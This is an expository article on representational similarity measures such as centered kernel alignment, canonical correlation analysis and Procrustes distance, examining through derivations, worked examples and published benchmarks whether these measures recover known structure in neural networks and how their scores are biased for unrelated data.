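# Whether similarity measures such as CKA recover known structure in neural networks

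## What similarity measures compute and what counts as known structure

A representational similarity measure takes the internal activity of two neural networks on the same inputs and returns one number for how similar that activity is. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is among the most widely used in machine learning. Related measures include canonical correlation analysis, Procrustes distance and, from neuroscience, representational similarity analysis. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes neuroscientists who compare brain recordings with artificial networks to decide which network best models a brain region, and machine-learning researchers who compare vision models with people to test whether the models have learned human-like representations. Researchers who compare artificial networks with each other usually want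 to know whether two training runs learn the same representations, or which layers of a deep network correspond to which layers of a shallower one.

All these conclusions depend on the similarity score measuring what its users think it measures. Researchers can test this only on pairs of networks whose relationship they already know, and such pairs are scarce.

### Activations and representations

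An artificial neural network is a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the outputs of the previous layer. For n inputs, the activations of a layer with p neurons form an n × p matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs.

Two such matrices can't be compared column by column, neuron 1 with neuron 1, because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, and their outgoing connections to match, doesn't change what the network computes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out a more general case. If the next layer computes σ(XW + β) from the activations X, then replacing X by XA and the weights W by A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix A. A feature that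 one network represents in a single neuron may therefore be spread over dozens in a retrained copy. The two layers may also differ in width.

Li and colleagues matched neurons across networks by correlation in 2015. In 2018, Wang and colleagues searched for groups of neurons in two networks that could linearly reproduce each other, but in intermediate layers they found only very small ones.

### Linear CKA, step by step

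Similarity measures can avoid the problem by comparing relations between inputs instead of comparing neurons. If a network responds to a cat and a dog in nearly the same way, and to a truck quite differently, that pattern does not depend on how its neurons are numbered. Linear CKA implements this idea in three operations.

1. Center each column: subtract the neuron's mean activation over the inputs. Call the centered matrices X and Y.
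2. For each network, take the inner product of every pair of rows. This gives two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries are large and positive where the network treats two inputs alike.
3. Read each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The third step simplifies. The sum of products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ equals ‖YᵀX‖², where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. So

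CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The value runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two tables are proportional.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose two networks with two neurons each process four photographs, two of animals and two of vehicles. In both networks, neuron 1 separates animals from vehicles. Neuron 2 responds to brightness in network A and to close-ups in network B.

| Photograph | A, raw | A, centered | B, raw | B, centered |
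|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (bright, close-up) | 5, 2 | 2, 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Dog (dark, distant) | 5, 0 | 2, −1 | 4, 2 | 2, −1 |
| Car (bright, distant) | 1, 2 | −2, 1 | 0, 2 | −2, −1 |
| Truck (dark, close-up) | 1, 0 | −2, −1 | 0, 4 | −2, 1 |

The inner products of the cat with all four photographs are 5, 3, −3, −5 in network A and 5, 3, −5, −3 in network B. Multiplying these entry by entry and adding the results gives 25 + 9 + 15 + 15 = 64. The other three rows also give 64 each, for a total of 256. Each table has a squared length of 4 × (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) = 272. Linear CKA is therefore 256/272, or about 0.94.

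That is a high score for two networks that agree on only one of the two things each of them registers. The reason lies in another way of writing the formula, which Kornblith and colleagues also derive. The variation in a representation divides into principal components, directions of activation space ranked by how much of the variation between inputs lies along them. Write uᵢ for the unit-length list of where the inputs fall along component i of X, and λᵢ for the corresponding eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which is proportional to the variance along that component. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

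CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)).

CKA compares every component of one network with every component of the other and weights each comparison by the product of the two eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues are 16 and 4 in both networks. The large components coincide and the small ones do not overlap, so the numerator is 16 × 16. The small component holds a fifth of the variance, yet its complete mismatch lowers the score by only 0.06. In trained networks with hundreds of components, the same weighting can leave most of them with almost no influence on the score.

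The word "kernel" refers to step 2, where one can replace the plain inner product with another function of two rows, such as the radial basis function, which gives more weight to close pairs. Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments. Statisticians have known the linear version as the RV coefficient since the 1970s. Debiased CKA uses the same formula with an estimator that removes an upward bias. The correction matters when there are few inputs relative to neurons, because plain CKA can then be spuriously high, as *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

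### The other measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate best across inputs, then repeatedly finds the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with those already found. A common summary is the mean of the squared correlations. In the notation above, this is Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p, where p is the smaller of the two neuron counts. The sum is the same as in CKA but without the eigenvalues. In the example, the mean equals one half.

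Two variants of CCA restore some weight to the major directions. SVCCA first discards the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to account for 99 per cent of the variance, and then averages the canonical correlations of what remains. PWCCA keeps every component and takes a weighted average, Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation and αᵢ adds up how strongly the i-th canonical direction overlaps with each neuron of the first network. The SVCCA score depends heavily on the cut-off. For the four photographs, it is 0.5 at 99 per cent but would be 1 at 80 per cent, because SVCCA would then drop the small component from both networks.

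Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance left between two representations after rotating or reflecting one to lie as close as possible to the other, min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. Its square is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of singular values. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) first center both matrices and divide each by its Frobenius norm, so the squared distance lies between 0 and 2.

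Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks by tabulating the distances between each network's representations of every pair of inputs, then correlating the two tables, often by rank. The analyst chooses both the distance measure and the type of correlation, so RSA is a framework rather than a single formula.

The linear regression score is the share of variance in one representation that a linear fit from the other explains. When Y predicts X, the score is ‖QᵧᵀX‖² / ‖X‖², where Qᵧ is an orthonormal basis for the columns of Y. Neuroscientists tend to use a variant in which they predict each neuron separately on held-out inputs, correlate the predictions with the measured responses, and report the median correlation over neurons.

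Each measure ignores some changes to a representation and responds to others. The table lists the main cases and each measure's score for the four photographs.

| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.94 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
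| SVCCA (99% of variance) | Yes | Yes | Only if the retained subspace is unchanged | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (squared distance) | Yes | Only after normalizing | No | 0.40, where 0 is identical |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | Yes | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| Linear regression (A predicted from B) | Yes | Yes | For the predicting network only | 0.80 |

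Rotating a representation can change its PWCCA score because PWCCA's weights depend on individual neurons. Rotation can also change the RSA score if the analyst measures distance by Pearson correlation across neurons, the original choice in neuroscience.

Researchers disagree about the last invariance, to invertible linear maps. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argued that a measure should ignore such maps because the next layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues replied with a theorem about layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. If two representations of this kind have full rank, an invertible map turns one into the other, so a measure that ignores these maps must give all such representations the same score. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than their training set has examples. Kornblith and colleagues also objected that training is sensitive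 to scale and that retrained networks share their large components, which CCA ignores. In their experiments, CKA was much better than CCA at matching corresponding layers of retrained convolutional networks. The objection to CCA is convincing for wide layers and few inputs, but it doesn't show that CKA's own weighting is right. Kornblith and colleagues left open whether another weighting would work better in some settings.

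### Why a score needs checking

Among the seven scores for the toy example, those where 1 means identical range from 0.50 to 0.94. Similarity measures also disagree on real models. Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in random seed, the number that fixes initial weights and data order. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. By CKA, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. The PWCCA result suggests that retraining changes a network more than depth does, while the CKA result suggests roughly the opposite.

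The measures do sometimes agree, though. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech with an external standard. This standard was the arrangement of vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which signal processing recovers without using any of the networks under study. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Much of that agreement came from the easier task of separating trained models from untrained controls. Among the 16 trained models and conventional sound features, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and for English alone the lowest was 0.64. In this study, the measures agreed reliably on coarse differences but much less on the fine ones that researchers usually care about.

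The same experiment shows that a raw score means little by itself. Networks with random weights reached 0.50 on RSA, 0.67 on linear CKA and 0.83 on a Procrustes similarity, so a score of 0.8 would be well above the untrained level on RSA but below it on Procrustes. Results also depend on the choice of inputs. When Khaous and Wisniewski drew different sets of five vowel categories at random, the measured advantage of trained models over conventional sound features changed by 0.146 on average, which is more than the advantage itself, 0.0545. Equal differences in score also don't represent equal differences in similarity. CKA is a cosine, and a cosine of 0.95 still leaves an angle of 18 degrees.

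Comparing what networks do can only partly test a similarity measure. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than fifty measures, separates representational similarity, which concerns activations, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifier accounts for the whole difference. But two networks can behave alike and have quite different representations. Differences in behavior can therefore show that a measure misses real differences in representation, but matching outputs cannot show that a measure is wrong to report a difference. No measure stands out overall in the evaluations that the survey collects.

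### Where the right answer is known

Known structure here means a fact about a network, or about the relation between two networks, that is fixed by construction, training or editing before any measure is applied. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 measures, distinguishes two ways of getting such facts. The first grounds similarity in predictions. If two models' outputs differ, their representations should differ too. This needs few assumptions but does not reveal whether the difference arose in the representation or in the classifier on top of it. The second grounds similarity in design, by building groups of networks that should be more similar within a group than across groups, and it is valid only if that expectation is correct.

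Six sources of known structure recur in the literature.

- **Matched design.** Train one architecture several times from different seeds. Layer 5 of one copy should resemble layer 5 of another more than it resembles layer 2. The answer is only as good as the belief that retraining preserves each layer's role.
- **Unrelated data.** Compare representations that have nothing in common, such as random matrices. Any similarity beyond the floor is an artifact. The floor itself can move: the Procrustes score of two random representations rises with their dimension.
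- **Edits of known effect.** Take one representation, delete or alter part of it, and check separately what was lost, for example by training a simple classifier on what remains. Ding and colleagues ask of a measure that it respond to edits that damage function (sensitivity) and stay put under changes that do not (specificity).
- **A known target network.** Put an artificial network where a brain would normally be and see whether the measure picks out the candidate with the same architecture. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, took this approach, following Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 had tried the standard tools of neuroscience on a microprocessor.
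- **Planted features.** Decide in advance what a network encodes. ReSi does this through training data, adding artificial cues that give away the correct label for a chosen share of examples. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, do it by construction, computing activations directly from a list of features.
- **Known sub-tasks.** Train networks on tasks assembled from parts, so that a network practiced in more of the parts should come closer to one trained on the whole. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, use this for recurrent networks, whose activity unfolds over time.

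Experimenters know the correct answer almost for certain when they use random projections or four-part toy tasks, but these settings are not much like a large trained model. Retrained copies of a real model are more realistic, but the correct answer is less certain.

### Architecture, features and computation

Researchers who report that two networks are similar may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

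One kind of known structure is architecture, or how a network is wired, such as whether it has recurrent connections. Han and colleagues cite earlier arguments for recurrence in the visual system that rested partly on recurrent models predicting neural responses better. That inference assumes that similar activity implies similar wiring, but Prinz and colleagues had shown in 2004 that many different configurations of a neural circuit can produce the same behavior.

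Another kind of known structure is the set of features, the properties of the input that a network encodes. Liu and colleagues write the activations as y = Az, where z lists the features present in an input and A is the matrix that packs them into neurons. The inner product of two inputs' activations is then zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ. CKA compares tables of these inner products, so its score depends on the packing as well as the features, and two networks with identical features but different packing can score low. Liu and colleagues do not call this an error in the measure. The packing is relevant to how well activity in one network lines up linearly with activity in another, but it confounds a measurement of what the two networks represent in common.

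The third is computation, the process that turns input into output. A recurrent network's activity traces a path through activation space. Guilhot and colleagues note that CKA and Procrustes compare the shapes of these paths but not how the activity moves along them. Two networks could pass through the same states even if one drifts slowly to a decision and the other jumps there and waits. They therefore test dynamical similarity analysis, which compares the rules governing how activity changes over time, alongside the two older measures.

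## Matching layers between retrained copies of one network

Before 2019, researchers who retrained a network and compared the copies mostly used variants of CCA, and often found quite different internal representations. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained one convolutional network twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The first and last layers of the two copies scored as similar, but the middle layers did not. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared groups of five networks using PWCCA. In the later layers, networks trained on correct labels were more alike than networks that had memorized random labels, though they still differed from one another. Wide networks were also more alike than narrow ones.

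Low scores like these may arise because the copies really differ or because the measure misses what they share. Morcos and colleagues had tested PWCCA on artificial data that mixed a shared signal with unrelated noise. As the proportion of noise grew, plain CCA underestimated the shared part, while PWCCA stayed nearly constant. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a check that uses trained networks instead.

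### The 2019 test

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) reports a test on ten copies of Tiny-10, a small network with eight convolutional layers, an averaging layer and an output layer. The copies were trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The test left out the output layer. Each of the remaining nine layers in each copy was matched to the most similar layer in every other copy, and a match counted as correct if both layers were at the same position. This gave 810 matches (10 copies × 9 other copies × 9 layers). Random guessing would get one in nine right, or 11.1 per cent.

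| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with a radial basis function kernel (three bandwidths) | 80.6%, 99.1%, 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation, mean squared correlation) | 9.9%, 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA (mean correlation, mean squared correlation) | 1.4%, 10.6% |
| Random guessing | 11.1% |

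Linear CKA made about six errors in 810 matches, while PWCCA did no better than guessing. CCA's mean correlation matched only 1.4 per cent of layers correctly, which is far below chance, so it must systematically give higher scores to certain wrong layers. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a range of cut-offs for SVCCA, and none revealed the order of the layers. Using only CKA's numerator, which leaves out the normalization, lowered accuracy to 22.2 per cent. Without normalization, a layer with large activations tends to score high against every other layer.

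### Why CCA fails on wide layers

The previous section's theorem concerns measures that, like CCA, are unchanged by any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues prove it in four steps. Let X and Y be any two representations of n inputs by p neurons, with p ≥ n, and suppose that the n rows of each matrix are linearly independent, meaning that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'.

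1. Add p − n rows to X to make a square matrix X′ whose rows are all independent. Such rows always exist. Do the same to Y to make Y′.
2. Both square matrices are invertible, so A = X′⁻¹Y′ exists and is invertible too.
3. By construction, X′A = Y′. The top n rows of this equation say that XA = Y.
4. If a measure s ignores invertible linear maps, then s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for any third representation Z. Since XA is Y, s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

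The proof doesn't depend on what X and Y contain, so the measure would give them the same score even if X came from a trained network and Y from a random number generator. Centering the columns lowers the threshold only slightly, to n − 1 neurons. The last row then equals minus the sum of the others, so a map that sends the first n − 1 rows of X to those of Y also sends the last row of X to the last row of Y. Linear regression has the same problem when the predicting layer is this wide, whatever the width of the other layer, because it can then fit any target perfectly.

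Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, ran the matching test under these conditions. They trained their own ten Tiny-10 networks and compared eight layers using 1,024 images. Even the narrowest layer has 2,304 neurons (6 × 6 positions × 64 channels). CCA matched 12.5 per cent of layers, exactly one in eight, with a standard error of zero, as expected if all the candidates tied and the software always returned the same one. The theorem does not apply to linear CKA, which matched 94.4 per cent, or to Procrustes distance, which matched only 66.0 per cent. CKA's weighting must therefore contribute to its success, as well as its invariances.

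The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the 2019 test, because the widest layers of Tiny-10 have 16,384 neurons and Kornblith and colleagues used the 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 training set. CCA still failed, probably in part because of layer width. Even when two representations have nothing in common, their mean squared canonical correlation averages about q/n, where q is the number of neurons in the wider one and n is the number of images. For a narrow layer deep in one copy, this baseline is about 0.33 against the other copy's first layer and 0.05 against its eighth. If the baseline alone determined every match, all layers from the third onward would match one of the first two, and accuracy could not exceed two in nine. Both CCA results are within that limit. CCA probably also failed partly because it weights large and small principal components equally.

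### The Transformer version

An appendix to the same paper repeats the test on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with very different results. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that translates English into German. They compared the 12 sublayers of its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. These sublayers alternate between self-attention, which combines information from different words, and feed-forward processing, which treats each word separately. They read the activations at four points within each sublayer. All the sublayers have the same width, and the 75,804 word pieces used as inputs far outnumber the neurons in any of them. Random guessing would match a sublayer to its counterpart in another copy 8.3 per cent of the time.

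| Measure | After normalization | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding the sublayer's input back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| PWCCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 85.4% | 86.9% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
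| CKA, radial basis function (middle bandwidth) | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

Every measure did far better than chance. CCA, which had failed on the convolutional network, beat linear CKA at three of the four points and averaged 91.5 per cent accuracy to linear CKA's 83.5. CKA did best with a radial basis function kernel whose bandwidth was 0.4 times the median distance between inputs. This version led at three of the four points, but by only 3 to 8 percentage points over the best CCA variant. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, accuracy fell to between 70 and 77 per cent. The 0.4 setting had also done well on the convolutional network, which counts in its favor, but a researcher who didn't already know which layers matched would have had little basis for choosing it.

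Kornblith and colleagues do find a pattern here that CCA misses. After the scaling step is applied to the previous sublayer's output, CKA shows in every copy that attention sublayers resemble other attention sublayers more than feed-forward ones. The step multiplies each neuron by its own constant, an invertible linear map that leaves CCA scores unchanged. Detecting this pattern is a real advantage of CKA, but the matching test doesn't measure it. In that test, linear CKA and CCA differ widely in a network with wide layers of unequal size, but not in one with narrower layers of equal size.

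### What a correct match establishes

The 2019 result gave CKA a reputation as a tested measure. Han and colleagues cite it as their reason for choosing CKA, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) describes linear CKA as validated by it. Kornblith and colleagues originally claimed less, calling the test a sanity check and conceding that similarity between representations is an ill-defined problem, because it is unclear which aspects a measure should capture. They argue that networks differing only in their initial weights should intuitively be similar, and that a useful measure should reflect this. They also support keeping information about scale, because distances between activations have proved useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one image to another.

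Linear CKA's success partly answers the objection that the appeal to intuition is circular, since it assumes that retrained copies learn similar representations, which was the question in dispute. Linear CKA made only six errors in 810 matches. That can't be luck, so the copies must share something specific to each layer's position that CCA failed to find. The low SVCCA scores that Raghu and colleagues reported for middle layers are therefore weak evidence that those layers differ between copies. CCA's failure casts less doubt on the PWCCA findings, because Morcos and colleagues averaged each channel over all image positions, which left far fewer neurons than images, and compared groups of networks at a fixed layer. Kornblith and colleagues later confirmed with CKA that wider networks learn more similar representations.

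The copies could still share something trivial at each position, such as layer size. Suppose a measure ignored the activations, compared only the number of neurons in each layer, and guessed among ties. The nine layers of Tiny-10 come in five sizes: two layers have 16,384 neurons, three have 8,192, one has 4,096, two have 2,304 and one has 64. On average, this rule would match one layer correctly for each size, or five in nine. That is 55.6 per cent, higher than linear regression and every variant of CCA in the 2019 table. The rule would be useless on the Transformer, where all sublayers have the same width, so the Transformer test is cleaner, though less famous.

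Even when layers have equal widths, any property that changes steadily with depth and only slightly with seed could reveal a layer's position. Ding and colleagues ran a similar seed test on BERT and found that probing accuracy, which is how well a simple classifier can predict a label from a layer's activations, behaves this way. Matching layers by probing accuracy alone could therefore work fairly well, even though two layers with equal accuracy may arrange the inputs in entirely different ways. Ding and colleagues use the same finding to defend the test, arguing that a good measure should respond more to depth than to seed because depth changes what a classifier can decode and the seed barely does. This justifies rejecting a measure that fails the test, but passing does not show that a measure tracks the features two layers share.

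Layers at the same position in different copies can also differ considerably. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, the network on which Tiny-10 is modeled, and compared them using RSA on 1,000 test images. The copies' accuracies on CIFAR-10 ranged from 84.4 to 85.9 per cent. Their first layers agreed closely, but by the last convolutional layer the distance tables shared only 44 per cent of their variance. Later layers resembled other layers of their own network more than they resembled the same layer of another copy. The matching test cannot detect this because it ranks only the other copy's layers against one another, so the correct layer can rank first even with a low score.

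The copies differed mostly in how they represented individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations within each of the ten classes and compared only the distances between these averages, the shared variance in the last convolutional layer rose to 88 per cent. Kornblith and colleagues had similarly found that two copies of Tiny-10 shared only about ten dimensions in the 64-neuron averaging layer, the same as the number of classes. These dimensions also have the largest variance, so CKA gives them the most weight. CKA may therefore match late layers correctly mainly because both copies have learned to separate the same ten classes to the same degree.

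The test also gives little basis for choosing between measures that pass it. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) introduces a version of CKA that corrects for how similar the inputs are to one another. On five copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, both this version and ordinary CKA matched every layer when averaged over the copies. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports that CKA failed at layer five on two copies of the same architecture trained on the same dataset. A single pair of networks is weak evidence against CKA, but the conflicting results suggest that the outcome can depend on which copies are compared.

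Nguyen and colleagues used linear CKA to compare retrained ResNets of different sizes. In small ones, layers corresponded across seeds much as they did in 2019. In very wide or deep ones, a long run of layers was highly dissimilar from one copy to the next. The researchers concluded that these representations are unique to each trained model, and they had independent evidence about what dominates them. By the 2019 criterion alone, though, the same result would count as a failure of CKA. The criterion assumes that retraining preserves what each layer does, so a failed match could mean either that CKA is at fault or that the assumption is false.

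## High scores between unrelated representations

Linear CKA can give two matrices of independent random numbers a similarity score above 0.9, even though they have nothing in common and a good measure should score them near zero. Random matrices are a clearer test than retrained copies of a network, because nobody knows exactly how similar two layers in retrained copies should be.

### The expected score for random data

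Two unrelated representations, X and Y, each with n inputs and p neurons, can be simulated by drawing every activation independently from a standard normal distribution. Linear CKA is the cosine between their inner-product matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The averages of the terms in this cosine can be calculated separately.

1. Each diagonal entry of a table is an input's inner product with itself. It is a sum of p squares, so it averages p. There are n such entries.
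2. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products of independent numbers. It averages 0, and its square averages p. There are n(n − 1) such entries, or roughly n².
3. The numerator of CKA adds up the products of matching entries. The diagonals contribute about n × p × p = np². The off-diagonal products are negative as often as positive, so on average they contribute nothing.
4. The squared length of each table is about np² from the diagonal plus n²p from everything else.
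5. The cosine is therefore about np² / (np² + n²p) = p/(n + p).

If we include the small terms dropped here and account for centering, the ratio of expectations is exactly p/(n + p). The expected CKA is the expectation of a ratio, which is almost identical to the ratio of expectations when there are hundreds of inputs and neurons.

Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have layers 4,096 neurons wide. For that width, the formula gives:

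| Number of inputs | Expected linear CKA between unrelated representations |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.17 |

Bringing the score below 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs.

The high scores come from the diagonals of the two similarity tables, which agree whatever the networks compute because every input resembles itself in every representation. With 200 inputs, each table has 200 diagonal entries near 4,096 and 39,800 off-diagonal entries that are typically about 64 in size. After squaring, the diagonal entries make up 95 per cent of the total. Adding inputs reduces this effect because, with n inputs, the number of off-diagonal entries grows with n² and the number of diagonal entries only with n.

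Neurons in trained networks have correlated activations, which lowers the floor. The same derivation works with p replaced by the participation ratio, γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. This ratio equals p when the variance is spread evenly over p components, and 1 when it all lies along one. With 200 inputs, a layer with 4,096 neurons but a participation ratio of 50 would have a floor of 50/(50 + 200), or 0.2. The floor calculated from a layer's width is therefore the worst case, and the actual inflation depends on the data.

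### Removing the diagonal

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 features with other random matrices that had the same number of inputs and between 10 and 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. For n inputs and unequal widths p₁ and p₂, the expected ordinary CKA score is approximately √(p₁/(n + p₁)) × √(p₂/(n + p₂)), which rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range.

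The debiased estimator goes back to work by Song and colleagues on measuring statistical dependence. It works as follows.

1. Set the diagonal of each table to zero.
2. Center each table with slightly altered divisors. From each off-diagonal entry, subtract its row total and its column total, each divided by n − 2, and add the grand total divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Leave the diagonal at zero.
3. Take the cosine between the two resulting tables, as before.

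The altered divisors compensate for the missing diagonal. For unrelated data, the numerator now averages exactly zero. Individual scores can be slightly negative, so the range is −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

Murphy and colleagues then turned to brain recordings, where inputs are scarce. They compared two image classifiers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of three people viewing 720 images, and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of people viewing 1,854 images. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that each image was paired with the response to a different one. Ordinary CKA scored the shuffled fMRI data only slightly below the real data, and it scored the shuffled and real MEG data equally. Debiased CKA gave small positive scores for the real fMRI data, but zero for the real MEG data and for all the shuffled data. Only the debiased scores reproduced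 the pattern from earlier work in which early visual regions resemble early network layers and later regions resemble later ones.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA also responds to a generalized pattern of brain activity during image viewing. A simpler explanation is that the diagonal entries of the similarity table keep inflating the score after the inputs are shuffled, because shuffling moves rows and columns together and leaves those entries on the diagonal. Real recordings probably also have a lower participation ratio than random numbers, which would explain why shuffled brain data and random data score differently.

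The size of a brain region also affects the score. The primary visual cortex averaged 997 measurement points per person, while the left fusiform face area averaged 112. For random data of those sizes, the formula predicts that the larger region would score about twice as high against any given network layer.

### Recording only some of the neurons

Debiased CKA has a different problem when researchers record only part of a neural population. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then underestimates similarity. The denominator of CKA compares each population with itself, so every recorded neuron also meets itself in the calculation. This enlarges the denominator just as the diagonal enlarges the numerator in ordinary CKA. If Q neurons are recorded from each of two populations with participation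 ratio γ, the debiased score averages about

true CKA / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q).

Chun and colleagues tested this on simulated populations that respond linearly to random inputs and have a true CKA of exactly 1. With 300-dimensional inputs and 200 recorded neurons, the formula gave 0.40. Their own estimator, which also excludes the terms that pair a neuron with itself, gave values close to 1.

They also tested the measures on real brain recordings with a known answer, by splitting the electrodes in one region of one monkey into two separate sets. Both sets sample the same population, so the true CKA should average 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the corrected estimator stayed close to 1. The correction also changed a conclusion about the primary visual cortex. Debiased CKA suggested that this region already separates categories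 of objects, but the corrected scores between categories were near 1, which implies that it doesn't.

Chun and colleagues argue that Murphy and colleagues misinterpreted their own test. Debiased CKA gives zero for random matrices of any width, but it can still depend on the number of neurons in other cases. In the formula above, the error shrinks the true value by a constant factor. A true value of zero stays zero, so a test with unrelated data cannot detect the error.

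The correct CKA between random matrices depends on what the neurons stand for. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) consider the same pair of independent Gaussian matrices and arrive at the same formula, but take the true CKA to be 1. This is because they treat the neurons as samples from two infinite populations in which each input resembles only itself, so both populations have the same table of inner products. On this reading, the 0.95 expected for 4,096 neurons and 200 inputs is slightly too low rather than far too high. The two answers differ in whether the number of neurons or the number of inputs goes to infinity first.

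Zero is the better answer for an artificial network because its layers have a fixed width, researchers can read every neuron, and they can usually add more inputs. The neuron correction matters mainly for brain recordings, or when someone analyzes a random subset of a layer's neurons. Superposition can also cause low scores between networks that encode the same features, a separate problem covered later.

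### A distance instead of a cosine

No correction can remove the bias from CKA completely. Xiong and colleagues prove this with a simple family of cases. Suppose neurons can respond to inputs in only two ways, and the two response patterns are uncorrelated. Every neuron in population A follows the first pattern. In population B, a share q follows the first and the rest follow the second. The true CKA is then

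q / √(q² + (1 − q)²),

which is 0.71 when q is one half. An experimenter who records N neurons from B learns only how many follow the first pattern. For any rule that turns this count into an estimate, the average estimate is a polynomial in q of degree at most N. The formula for CKA is not a polynomial, so the average estimate cannot equal it over any range of q. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimator of squared Procrustes distance.

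Xiong and colleagues therefore study a quantity that avoids the division. Let K and H be the centered tables of inner products, each divided by the number of neurons. The squared centered kernel distance is

‖K‖² + ‖H‖² − 2⟨K, H⟩,

averaged over pairs of inputs, where ⟨K, H⟩ is the sum of products of matching entries. Each of the three terms has an unbiased estimator. All three estimators skip pairs in which an input meets itself, and those for the first two terms also skip pairs in which a neuron meets itself.

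The variance of the estimate shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons increase, at a rate that does not depend on the number of input dimensions. Adding only inputs or only neurons eventually stops reducing the variance, so Xiong and colleagues recommend using similar numbers of both. The variance followed the predicted pattern in their simulations, trained image networks and monkey recordings, while the variance of CKA behaved irregularly.

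The distance has the drawback of depending on scale. Doubling every activation in one network changes it, even though the pattern of similarities stays the same. It also has no fixed value for unrelated networks, because without the cross term it depends only on the sizes of K and H. Xiong and colleagues do not claim it is better than CKA, and they agree with Klabunde and colleagues that researchers should use several measures together.

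### Calibrating a score by shuffling

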